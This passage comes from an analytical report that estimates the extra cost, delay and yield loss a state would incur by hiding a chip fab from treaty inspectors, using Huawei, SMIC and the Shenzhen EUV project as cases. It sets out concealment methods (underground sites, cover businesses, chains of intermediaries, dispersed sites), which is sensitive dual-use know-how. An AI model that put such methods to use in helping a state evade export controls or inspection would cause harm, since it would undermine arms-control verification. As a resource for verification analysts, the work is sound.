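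A cover business also limits the size of the hidden fab. If a site has a 20 MW power supply and its declared business uses 12 MW, 8 MW is left for the fab. Assuming a fab needs 2–4 MW per 1,000 wafer starts a month, that could support at most 2,000–4,000 wafer starts a month. An inspector can make the same calculation for water and cooling capacity, and the lowest result is the fab's maximum size. A state that needed more chips would have to use a larger site or several smaller ones.

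### Buying tools indirectly

Huawei's network of affiliated fabs is the best-documented case of a state-backed company obtaining tools through other firms. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. That was 27% more than the year before, and up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies, even though Huawei itself was on the Entity List.

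Tools for an open 7 nm fab cost about $190 million per 1,000 wafer starts a month (75% of $250 million). At that price, $7.3 billion would equip about 39,000 wafer starts a month. If Huawei's affiliates paid 50% more, the same sum would equip only 26,000. The mark-up could therefore be calculated from the capacity they installed, but the network also makes memory and other products, and no public source divides the spending among them.

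*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing a mark-up. It reports that Japanese toolmakers earned margins "fattened by order expedites" when Chinese companies rushed to stockpile equipment ahead of new controls. It gives no percentage, and the companies paid extra for speed rather than secrecy. Firms outside the Entity List could order directly from the manufacturers, so Huawei's affiliates may have paid close to the normal price for many tools. Huawei's network is good evidence that indirect buying can reach a large scale when the rules have gaps, but weak evidence of how much it would add to the cost of equipment without those gaps.

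A treaty that required approval for every tool sale would leave fewer gaps. The hidden buyer might then depend on a chain of intermediaries, each charging for the risk. If each one added 15% to the price, two would raise it by 32% and three by 52%. The state might also buy 10–20% more equipment for spare parts, because the manufacturer's engineers could not visit. Together these assumptions give a tool multiplier of about 1.5–1.8.

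A hidden fab could need more spares than this. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that if Washington required a licence to sell or service any equipment with American content, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, or would stop working. A hidden fab meant to run for years would have to stock parts from the start or keep buying them secretly. Stockpiling also adds a financing cost. At 5% interest, a tool stored for three years costs 16% more by the time it is used.

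The premium would vary by tool. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai firm AMEC to replace foreign suppliers of some relatively mature etching tools whatever Western governments do, but few firms make the most advanced tools. If tools that only foreign firms make account for 40% of tool spending at normal prices, and the fab pays double for those and the normal price for domestic tools, the tool multiplier is 1.4 and the whole fab costs 30% more.

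Domestic toolmaking could eventually remove most of the premium. Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, partly to copy foreign machines. Developing such tools is expensive, but little of that expense would count as a cost of hiding if the country had already developed them for its open fabs.

Huawei's fabs are visible, so any premium they pay comes from export controls, not hiding. If an open fab in the same state would pay 1.2 times the unrestricted price for tools and a hidden one would pay 1.5 times, the tool multiplier in the formula is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

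### Splitting the line among sites

SMIC is the clearest example of what it takes to run one production line in two buildings. An automated overhead track, called a "wafer bridge", carries wafers between two of its fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, the bridge creates a continuous cleanroom and effectively makes the buildings one fab. One building is on the Entity List, while the other is allowed to import tools for older processes. Patel and colleagues infer that the buildings share tools or wafers from the physical connection and SMIC's incentives.

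SMIC has divided the fab legally, but the buildings are still close enough to share equipment, so the split need not duplicate much. It also hides little, since anyone with satellite images can see both buildings. Sites far enough apart to hide each other's purpose could share equipment only by carrying wafers by road, which risks contamination. To avoid that, the state would have to give each site a complete small line.

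The scaling rule for small fabs gives a rough estimate of the total. If cost rises with capacity to the power b, dividing one fab into n equal ones changes the cost as follows:

Cost of n sites ÷ cost of one site = n^(1 − b)

If b is between 0.6 and 0.8, as assumed for open fabs, two sites cost 15–32% more than one, and five sites cost 38–90% more. The baseline must be a single open fab with the same total capacity. Also applying the small-fab adjustment to each site would count the same cost twice.

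Counting individual tools provides a check. Suppose, with invented figures, that each wafer in the earlier 7 nm fab, which starts 5,000 wafers a month, needs 35 passes through an advanced DUV machine. Each machine costs $70 million and can make 100,000 passes a month. A single fab needs 175,000 passes a month, so it needs two machines and perhaps a spare. Splitting production across five smaller sites means each needs only 35,000 passes a month but still has to buy a whole machine, which is idle about two-thirds of the time.

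The five sites need five machines without spares, or ten with one spare per site, compared with three for the single fab. The two to seven extra machines would cost $140–490 million, or 6–20% of the original $2.5 billion. Going without spares in a small fab costs more than it saves. American Affairs explains that the most expensive machines become bottlenecks when they fail, and that a large fab needs proportionally much less spare capacity to cover for a broken one.

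Inspection tools have a similar problem, because each type detects different faults and even a small line needs most of the types. Suppose the single fab has ten of these tools, at $8 million each, and each small site needs at least six. The five sites would need 30, which adds $160 million, or another 6%. These two groups of tools alone would raise the cost by 12–26%. The remaining tools, the cleanrooms and the utilities could plausibly bring the increase to the 38–90% that the scaling rule gives. Because the inputs here are invented, they can only test whether that range is reasonable.

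Even this assumes that the state can buy matching equipment. American Affairs reports that Intel and TSMC have long used a strategy called "copy exactly", in which they improve a process at one fab, then reproduce its tools and processing steps at the others. A state that took whatever machines its intermediaries could find would end up with different machines at different sites. It would have to pay more for matching tools or adjust the process separately at each site, which would take engineers away from improving yield.

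The table gives the resulting ranges for the imaginary fab. In the last column, the duplicated tools also cost 1.5 times the normal price.

| Form of concealment | Main inputs | Cost ratio, normal tool prices | Cost ratio, tools at 1.5 times normal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Building multiplier 1.3–3 | 1.08–1.5 | 1.45–1.88 | Excavation inferred from Jurong and LBNF; services and tool premium assumed |
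| Cover facility | Building multiplier 1–1.5; net cost of cover 5–50% of the fab | 1.05–1.63 | 1.43–2.0 | Assumed, except the price of a declared 28 nm fab |
| Two sites | Exponent b of 0.6–0.8 | 1.15–1.32 | 1.58–1.81 | Assumed |
| Five sites | Exponent b of 0.6–0.8 | 1.38–1.90 | 1.90–2.62 | Assumed |

A state might combine these methods, for example by building two underground sites. The analyst should then apply the building multiplier at each site and add the cost of duplication, because adding two complete cost ratios would count the original fab twice.

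### Does a determined state care about money?

The extra costs in the table would probably not be enough on their own to deter a rich state that badly wants AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received about $30 billion in state funding in a single year. By comparison, paying $5 billion for a fab that should have cost $2.5 billion looks affordable. A poorer state might be unable to pay, but it would probably also lack the engineers and a working process.

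The estimates are still useful, because much of the extra money goes on things that even a rich state cannot easily get more of. Advanced lithography machines are the clearest case. Suppose a state has ten of the DUV machines described above and cannot get more. At one site, it might keep two as spares and run eight, enough for about 23,000 wafer starts a month. If it instead split them evenly among five sites and kept one spare at each, it could run only five, enough for about 14,000. Dispersal would therefore cut output by more than a third, and the state could not make up the loss by spending more.

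The supply of experienced staff sets a similar limit. If, whatever its size, a line needs 40 specialist engineers to cover all shifts, five lines need 200. A state with 120 to spare could run only three lines. It could recruit more from its open fabs, but their managers would notice the departures, and output there might fall.

Larger projects also involve more people who could reveal them. Mossey reports that about 150 people worked under contract on LBNF's excavation, which the project team expected to take three years, and Lee credited thousands of workers with building Jurong. Excavation crews don't need to know what a cavern is for, but they know it exists. Tool installers and process engineers would know much more. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others. A project with 1,000 people would have a 61% chance of staying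 secret for five years, and one with 2,000 would have a 37% chance.

Buying tools also leaves evidence. The hypothetical fab would need almost $1.9 billion of tools at normal prices, about a quarter of what Huawei's network spent on foreign tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues, working outside government, mapped that network using company reports, ownership links and satellite images. A state that bought everything from domestic toolmakers would avoid foreign sales records, but more employees at those firms would have to know where the machines were going.

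## Estimating the added delay

A fab that takes three years to start volume production when built openly might take about five if the state hid it underground. The estimate depends on which stages secrecy lengthens and whether the delays follow one another or overlap.

### How the delays combine

Suppose a state that already has a chip industry openly builds a 7 nm fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month. If design and permits take 6 months, construction 14, tool installation 8 and qualification 8, the fab reaches its first useful output, the start of volume production, after 36 months. Thirty of those months come after construction starts, which fits the 28–32 months that McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* gives for East Asia. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time to build a fab at three to five years, so three years is quick but realistic for an experienced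 builder.

The state can buy tools and recruit staff while the builders work. Installation has to wait for whichever of the three takes longest:

Time to first output = design + longest of (site, tools, staff) + installation + qualification

The critical path is the chain of stages that sets the finishing date. If the site takes 14 months and the tools take 12, the tools can arrive two months late without delaying the finish. The formula is a simplification, since installers can start before every tool has arrived, but an analyst who uses it will avoid counting simultaneous delays twice.

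### The site and the tools

The two cavern projects used earlier to estimate costs also give a range for digging time. LBNF's three-year excavation plan works out at roughly 7,000 cubic metres of rock a month. Jurong took about seven years from ground-breaking to opening, or more than 30,000 cubic metres a month. The 300,000 cubic metres assumed earlier for an underground fab would take under 10 months to dig at Jurong's pace and about 42 months at LBNF's.

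Neither pace fits well, because LBNF is very deep and Jurong was large enough for many crews to dig at once. The schedule here assumes 18 months of digging. Crews could fit out the first caverns while others were still digging, but tools would have to wait until the blasting and dust had stopped. Finishing the floors, air and power would take another 8 months, so the site would be ready after 26 months instead of 14. A shortage of experienced builders has slowed some open fabs, and it could lengthen the delay further because a secret project would have fewer builders to choose from.

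Tool deliveries are harder to predict because one missing type of tool can stop the whole line. Suppose the line needs 50 types, and each has a 95% chance of arriving within 18 months, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 arrive in time is 8%. If each type has a 99% chance, the chance of having all 50 rises to 61%. The average delivery time is therefore a poor guide to when the line will be complete.

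The schedule assumes a lead time of 12 months for tools bought openly and 24 months for tools bought through intermediaries. Twelve months may be optimistic for the most advanced equipment. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at one of Samsung's American fabs, gives 12–18 months for EUV machines.

A state that makes its own tools could avoid the intermediaries, but it might still be short of lithography machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type used for 7 nm chips. The target is five machines a year, against ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). If the Chinese machines matched the speed assumed earlier for foreign ones, the hidden fab would need three, including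 a spare, which would take about seven months of national output at that rate.

*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC is still testing one of these new machines. The machine's lenses come from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

### Installing tools without the manufacturer

The Samsung engineer puts the assembly of an EUV machine at 4–5 months, or 7–9 including set-up in the fab. Set-up therefore takes roughly three or four months even with the manufacturer's help. The work does not end there. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

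The American export controls of October 2022, which barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, give some idea of what happens when these engineers leave. Bloomberg News' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that within days Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips. The Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* adds that suppliers stopped supporting the tools YMTC already had and paused the installation of new ones.

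YMTC survived the American withdrawal. It is one of five companies named in the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would restrict servicing and spare parts as well as sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. But Dutch and Japanese firms could still service Chinese fabs after the Americans left, so YMTC's survival is weak evidence about how a fab would do with no outside help.

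ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's advanced tools to stop working within a year if the engineers from Dutch and Japanese companies leave too. It also gives good reasons to doubt this. Most of those engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, so the fabs could employ them directly. Parts such as the lasers in DUV machines would be harder to replace, although Chinese and unauthorised suppliers can provide some of them. But TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* warns that outside repair firms may struggle with proprietary software and process settings.

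A hidden fab would have the same trouble with parts and more trouble hiring the engineers, since it would have to vet each of them. At the average tool price used earlier, its $1.9 billion of equipment comes to about 250 tools. An open fab that installs them in 8 months averages about 31 a month. If a hidden fab installed a third fewer each month, it would need 12 months. The one-third is an assumption because neither YMTC nor its suppliers published how much time the withdrawal added.

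### Staff and qualification

A shortage of skilled staff limits open fabs too. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, consider a large expansion plausible, but find that this shortage makes it unlikely that new manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative AI computing above 10^36 operations by 2034. This supports the earlier assumption that experienced staff are scarce. It does not show that a state would be unable to staff a small hidden fab, because the ceiling is for the whole industry and far above anything one such fab could produce.

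The type of experience matters too. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the bottleneck in production roles is often job-specific skill and retention, rather than formal education alone. Technicians are easier to train. The Samsung engineer puts their training time at 8–10 weeks for entry-level work and two years for full qualification.

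Suppose the hidden fab needs 120 experienced engineers. If vetting takes 6 months and the state can then move 10 engineers a month without crippling its open fabs, recruitment takes 18 months. Recruitment for an open fab might take 10 months. The extra 8 months would usually fall within the wait for the site or the tools.

Qualification is the last step, so any delay there adds to the total. If each cycle of trial wafers and adjustments takes two months, an open fab that needs four cycles qualifies in 8 months, and a hidden fab that needs seven takes 14. The extra cycles represent problems that an open fab would solve by asking the toolmaker or comparing results with another fab. Seven is an assumption, but 14 months is within the one to two years that the Samsung engineer says leading-edge fabs have needed for this kind of work.

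Inspection tools are a particular weakness. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) reports that KLA uses data from the advanced fabs it supplies to make its measuring machines more precise, and that Chinese firms had made very little progress with such machines. A fab with poorer inspection tools would take longer to find its faults, which would also reduce its yield once production began.

### The Shenzhen lithography project

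The secret project in which former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine is the best-documented case of hidden work on chipmaking. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which cites people with knowledge of the project, places it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Some of the engineers had recently retired from ASML. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name, and then recognised former colleagues at work. About 100 recent graduates work on copying parts of EUV and DUV machines, and a camera over each desk records them taking the parts apart and reassembling them.

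Huawei coordinates a wider network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. Its semiconductor staff often sleep at work during the week, and its teams do not know what the others are doing. The project reuses parts of older ASML machines and buys components second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon.

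China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, and the team completed its prototype EUV machine in early 2025. By December the machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Working chips would then arrive 9–11 years after the recruitment drive began. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips.

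The machine had still made no chips in August 2026, according to James. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that in October Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) was sceptical about how close the country was. The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) puts it three to five years from mass production, and the reporting does not connect it to Shenzhen.

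ASML had to invent the technology, while the Shenzhen team had existing machines to copy and people who had worked on them, so these dates don't show that secrecy makes tool development faster. The delay from secrecy is unknown because there is no similar open project for comparison. Reuters' sources blame the prototype's shortcomings largely on the difficulty of obtaining optics like those Zeiss makes, which results from export controls and inexperience.

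A state that can secretly recruit specialists and buy restricted parts could still struggle to run a fab. A fab has to keep hundreds of tools working together every day, while a prototype tool can sit idle for a week without ruining any wafers. Isolating teams from each other would probably also do more harm in a fab than in a tool laboratory. Separate teams can each copy one component, but engineers tracing a defect need data from every step that could have caused it.

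Given the 2028 and 2030 targets, a hidden fab that relied on Chinese EUV machines would have to wait for them, so the schedule here is based on a 7 nm process with DUV machines.

### A schedule for each form of concealment

The table combines these assumptions. It also adds two months to the design stage of every hidden fab, because fewer engineers would be cleared to work on it. The times for the site, tools and staff all run from the end of the design stage, so only the longest of the three counts towards the total.

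| Stage (months) | Open fab | Underground | Cover facility | Two sites above ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Site ready | 14 | 26 | 14 | 14 |
| Tools delivered | 12 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Staff recruited | 10 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Installation | 8 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Qualification | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **36** | **60** | **58** | **65** |

The open schedule is inferred from real fabs, and the additions for hidden fabs are assumed. For an underground fab, excavation is on the critical path, and secrecy adds 24 months. Adding up every delay in the column, including those for tools and staff, would give 44 months of added delay and a total schedule of almost seven years.

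A cover facility needs no excavation, but it saves only two months because the fab still has to wait for its tools. If the declared business gave the state a legitimate reason to buy those tools, they might arrive as quickly as for an open fab. Recruitment would then become the longest stage, and the total would fall to 52 months. These estimates assume the state wants to hide the production itself. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes claims, which Huawei denies, that it controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts. If the claims are true, the fronts hide who controls the fabs but not that they are fabs, so most of these delays would not apply.

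With two sites, the state needs about 20% more equipment, as in the cost estimate, and one crew has to install all of it. The total of 65 months assumes the state has enough engineers to qualify both sites at once. If one team had to qualify the first site before starting on the second, and the second took half as long, the total would be 72 months. The first site could start production before then, but so could part of a single large fab.

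For an underground fab, the pace of digging matters most. At LBNF's pace, the total rises from 60 months to 84. At Jurong's, it falls only to 58, because tool delivery then takes longer than the excavation. Qualification time matters second most, and a range of 8–24 months gives totals of 54–70. Tool delivery makes no difference until it takes longer than the excavation, but a 36-month delivery raises the total to 70. For a cover facility, only tool delivery and qualification matter much. An analyst who can refine only two or three estimates should start with these.

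The estimate also depends on the baseline. Suppose a ban on servicing meant that the state's open fabs also had to install tools without the manufacturers' engineers, so that installation took 12 months and qualification 10. An open fab would then take 42 months, and concealment would add 18 months instead of 24. If the open fab took five years for other reasons, such as slow permitting, concealment would still add 24 months, and the hidden fab would take seven years. Multiplying the five years by the original ratio of hidden to open build time, five to three, would give more than eight years, which is too long because slow permitting does not lengthen excavation.

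### Preparation before a treaty

A state could do much of this work before the treaty took effect. Breakout time starts with the decision to violate the treaty, so any earlier work shortens it. The next table assumes that a prepared site is ready for tools and that no design work remains.

| Already in place at the decision | Underground (months) | Cover facility (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 58 |
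| Tools only | 60 | 52 |
| Site only | 50 | 50 |
| Site and tools | 44 | 44 |
| Site, tools and cleared staff | 26 | 26 |

Stockpiling tools saves no time on an underground fab if the state still has to dig the caverns. Preparing the site alone saves 10 months, 8 of them from design. Stockpiled tools, a prepared site and cleared staff together bring the total down to about two years, less than the open fab takes in the first table. Hiding would still add delay, since an open fab with the same head start would need only 16 months for installation and qualification.

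States have stockpiled tools ahead of restrictions before. Fuller describes a surge of Chinese orders in the third quarter of 2023, before Dutch and Japanese controls took full effect. Treaty negotiations could give even more warning. More recently, lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, and by July there was a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In early December, Congress had still not settled which chip measures the bill would contain (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Chinese fabs have thus had at least eight months to stock up on parts.

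An estimate that assumes the state starts from bare ground on the day a treaty takes effect could be more than two years too long if the state began earlier. To correct it, the analyst needs to know how many tools the state bought before the treaty, how many of those it can account for, and whether it has any unexplained caverns or cleanrooms. A fab that was already working in secret when the treaty began would have no construction delay left.

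### AI in place of missing engineers

Much of a process engineer's work is analysing data, so AI could replace some of the experts a hidden fab lacked. The Samsung engineer considers AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. It could speed up planning, training and the search for causes of defects, but it could not make wafers pass through the tools or concrete cure any faster, or shorten the weeks or months of running that reveal a machine's faults. The engineer concludes that advanced chip capacity would grow by about 17–18% a year instead of 14%, but calls this a guess.

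That figure is for the whole industry, which has to wait for new EUV machines. A single fab that already had its tools could gain more. Suppose that analysis takes half a month of each two-month qualification cycle. If AI made the analysis instant, seven cycles would take 10.5 months instead of 14. If AI also found faults well enough to reduce the cycles to four, qualification would take 6 months, and the underground fab would be ready after 52 months instead of 60. The same AI would reduce the open fab's total from 36 months to at most 34, so the concealment penalty would shrink from 24 months to about 18.

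AI would make a bigger difference to a state that had prepared its site and tools, because recruitment would then be on the critical path. If the fab needed 40 experienced engineers instead of 120, recruitment would take 10 months instead of 18, and fewer people would know about the project. Faster recruitment and qualification together would cut the total from 44 months to 28.

No one seems to have published measurements of how much AI shortens process development, so these savings are assumed. Recent announcements are mostly about other work. For example, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites the software firm Cadence, which in June 2026 launched what it calls the first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design. Such a product could help a violator design its AI chip sooner, but a state would normally design the chip while building the fab, so the finishing date would stay the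 same.

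## Estimating the lost yield

If a hidden fab made dies as large as those in today's AI chips, concealment could reduce the number of working dies by between a fifth and a half, compared with an open fab using the same wafers. With dies of 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, the same faults would reduce it by no more than about a tenth. Die size matters because a single defect in the wrong place usually ruins the whole die, and a larger die is more likely to have one.

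### From defects to yield

Engineers describe the cleanliness of a process by its defect density, D, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. A die of area A has A × D of these defects on average. To turn this average into a yield, imagine cutting the die into n tiny squares, each with a chance of A × D ÷ n of containing a defect. If defects land independently of each other, the chance that every square is clean is (1 − A × D ÷ n)^n. As the squares shrink and n grows, this approaches the Poisson model of yield:

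Y = exp(−A × D)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the area of the main die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip as about 6.65 cm². At 0.10 defects per cm², a die of that size has a yield of exp(−0.665), or 51%. At 0.24 defects per cm², the yield falls to 20%. The same increase in defect density reduces the yield of a 1 cm² die only from 90% to 79%.

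The model also gives a simple formula for the penalty:

Hidden yield ÷ open yield = exp(−A × added defect density)

The ratio of a hidden fab's yield to an open fab's doesn't depend on the open fab's own defect density, so an analyst needs to estimate only how many defects hiding would add. Adding 0.05 defects per cm² leaves a hidden fab with 72% of the open fab's yield for a 6.65 cm² die, and 95% for a 1 cm² die.

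Published figures for TSMC's 7 nm process fit the model well. CSIS reports a yield of about 41.5% for Nvidia's processors in 2020 and more than 90% for Apple's A12 phone chip at a similar defect density. Nvidia's die measured about 8.3 cm² and Apple's about 0.8 cm². The Nvidia yield implies 0.11 defects per cm², and at that density the model gives a yield of 92% for the Apple chip. The match is weaker evidence if analysts calculated either yield with the same model.

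Real defects often cluster, because a scratch or a dirty nozzle damages several neighbouring dies and leaves the rest of the wafer alone. The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place and averaging the Poisson yield over that variation:

Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and a very large α gives the Poisson result. If α is 2, the yields of the AI die in the example are 56% and 31% instead of 51% and 20%, because more of the defects fall on dies that other defects have already ruined. An analyst has to use the same model throughout, because a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per cm² in the Poisson model but 0.37 in the clustered one.

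Neither model covers wafers that never reach the end of the line, or a misaligned layer that spoils nearly every die. Those losses need their own factors:

Overall yield = share of wafers finished × share of dies correctly aligned × die yield × packaging yield

### How hiding a fab adds defects

Vibration mainly affects alignment. A fab without EUV machines is more vulnerable because it builds its finest patterns in several steps that must line up. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a phone chip made with SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, N+3, and found wiring lines only 32.5 nm apart (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). That spacing points to quadruple patterning, in which repeated coating and etching turn each printed line into four. TSMC's comparable process needs only double patterning.

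Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* warns that yield in the wiring layers can fall abruptly once alignment errors exceed the tolerance. Vibration might therefore do no harm up to a certain level and ruin most dies above it. The state would discover such a problem while qualifying the process and have to fix it, so vibration is more likely to add cost and delay than to cause a lasting loss of yield.

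Airborne particles add to D. Builders set limits for cleanroom air with the ISO 14644-1 standard, which caps the number of particles of each size per cubic metre. They set limits for floors with "vibration criterion" curves, which cap the speed of movement at each frequency. Missing a limit can't be converted directly into a number of lost dies. Modern fabs also move wafers in sealed carriers with cleaner air than the room, so dust matters most when a carrier leaks or a technician opens a tool. Chemical vapours are a separate problem because they pass through ordinary particle filters, and in a converted factory they could come from the declared business next door.

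An unstable power supply destroys whole wafers. Suppose a fab starts 5,000 wafers a month and each spends three months in production, so that 15,000 are partly finished at any time. If a voltage dip every three months ruins 5% of those, the fab loses 750 of the 15,000 wafers it starts in that period, or 5%. Slower fabs lose more because each dip hits more unfinished wafers. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a wafer into finished chips, plus two months for packaging and assembly. With six months' worth of wafers in production, the same dips would ruin 10% of the wafers started.

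Moving wafers between sites is the easiest of these risks to underestimate. Suppose that each trip leaves three or four fatal particles on a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of about 707 cm². That adds 0.005 defects per cm² and reduces the yield of the AI die by about 3%, which engineers might not notice. Twenty trips add 0.10 defects per cm², which cuts the AI die's yield from 51% to 26%. The same twenty trips reduce the yield of a 1 cm² die only from 90% to 82%.

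Putting all the lithography at its own site would be far worse. Each wafer would make 70 trips, given the 35 passes assumed in the cost estimate, and the yield of the AI die would fall to 5%. This supports that estimate's assumption that each site would have a complete line.

Trips also take time, and some steps must follow each other within hours, before a bare surface oxidises or a light-sensitive coating degrades. If 2% of trips overrun and each overrun ruins the wafer, 67% of wafers survive twenty trips. If 0.2% of trips overrun, 96% survive.

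Losing outside help raises D more gradually, as tools with worn parts shed particles or drift from their settings. CSIS says a shortage of inspection tools is an important reason SMIC has struggled to improve its yield.

### Why a hidden fab would learn more slowly

Yield rises as engineers find the causes of defects. They test the finished dies, map the failures on each wafer, and compare the maps with records of which machine carried out each step. Finding small differences between machines this way takes many wafers. Suppose that the yield is about 20%, that each wafer holds 80 dies, and that one of two supposedly identical machines lowers the yield by half a percentage point. Engineers would need to send roughly 640 wafers through each machine to distinguish the effect from chance. A fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month and spreads them over four such machines would need about two weeks.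 At 1,000 wafers a month, it would need about eleven weeks. A site with only one such machine could not make the comparison.

Low volume handicaps any small fab, so its effect belongs in the baseline. Dispersal lowers yield further if the sites do not share data. Suppose D falls by 15% every time the total number of wafers processed doubles. When a single fab has reached 0.24 defects per cm², each of two isolated sites would have processed half as many wafers and would still be at 0.28. The yield of the AI die would then be 15% at the two sites, compared with 20% at the single fab. With five isolated sites, it would be about 10%.

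Compartmentalised teams like those in the Shenzhen lithography project would slow learning even at one site, because they would trace fewer faults in each round of changes. If a production wafer takes six months to finish, as JP Morgan estimates for SMIC, engineers can complete only four full rounds of changes and testing in two years. Trial wafers move faster, and inspection partway through the line can reveal faults earlier, but the final test must wait for finished dies.

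Suppose an open fab and a hidden fab each start with 0.50 defects per cm². Engineers in the open fab remove 17% of the remaining defects in each round, while engineers in the hidden fab remove 12% because they see less of the data. After two years, the open fab has 0.24 defects per cm² and a yield of 20%, while the hidden fab has 0.30 and a yield of 14%. The hidden fab needs almost another year to reach 0.24. An analyst can count this gap as lost yield or as a longer ramp, but counting it as both would overstate the penalty.

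A hidden fab would also miss the usual chance to refine its process on small chips first. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), phone makers tend to adopt a new process first, and AI chip designers follow about two years later, when the defect rate has fallen. Phone chips also provide high production volume. Huawei plans to try its new processor-stacking method in phone chips, which ship in the tens of millions, before using it for AI chips in 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

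But a state could do most of the learning at its open fabs. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing two of its 7 nm-class processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. A government with that power could probably also order a secret transfer to a hidden fab. The hidden fab would then start with fewer defects to find, although it would benefit fully only if its tools matched SMIC's.

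### SMIC as a natural experiment

SMIC is the nearest real case to a hidden fab because it has had to improve its yields with restricted access to tools, parts and advice. However, its record shows the effects of sanctions and inexperience rather than those of concealment.

In 2023, CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at roughly 50%. TSMC had reached 76% in early 7 nm production in 2017. Like SMIC, TSMC was working without EUV machines, so the extra patterning steps this requires cannot explain the whole gap.

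Yield estimates for AI chips differ widely. The table includes a figure from the Japanese bank Mizuho, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), and one from Bloomberg for the Chinese designer Cambricon, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. DIGITIMES collected the press reports from September 2024. The implied defect densities use the Poisson model and treat each reported figure as the yield of a single die.

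| Date | SMIC product | Reported yield | Implied defects per cm² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 nm chips | About 50% | Die size not specified | CSIS |
| September 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | 0.10 | Press reports, via DIGITIMES |
| September 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | 0.24 | Press reports, via DIGITIMES |
| February 2025 | Huawei AI chips | About 40% | 0.14 | Financial Times, via CSIS |
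| March 2025 | Ascend 910B die | About 20% | 0.24 | CSIS |
| March 2025 | Huawei phone chips | 50–70% | 0.26–0.51 | CSIS |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 30% | 0.18 | Mizuho, via TechNode |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Die size not specified | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% (assumed) | 0.26 | Epoch AI |

Nobody seems to have published a measured yield for SMIC's AI dies in 2026. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that N+3 can make production-quality phone chips, but expects low yields for the much larger dies in AI chips and gives no figure. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 1.37 cm² phone chip and calculates that an 8 cm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%.

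Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. The 910C contains two 910B dies, so the September 2024 figures of 20% and 50% can't both be yields for the same die. If the 20% counted finished 910C packages, and the manufacturer had joined the dies without testing them first, a 50% die yield and a 75% packaging yield would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 19%. CSIS, whose own sources rejected the Financial Times figure, similarly suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that worked at reduced performance, while the 20% covered only fully working ones.

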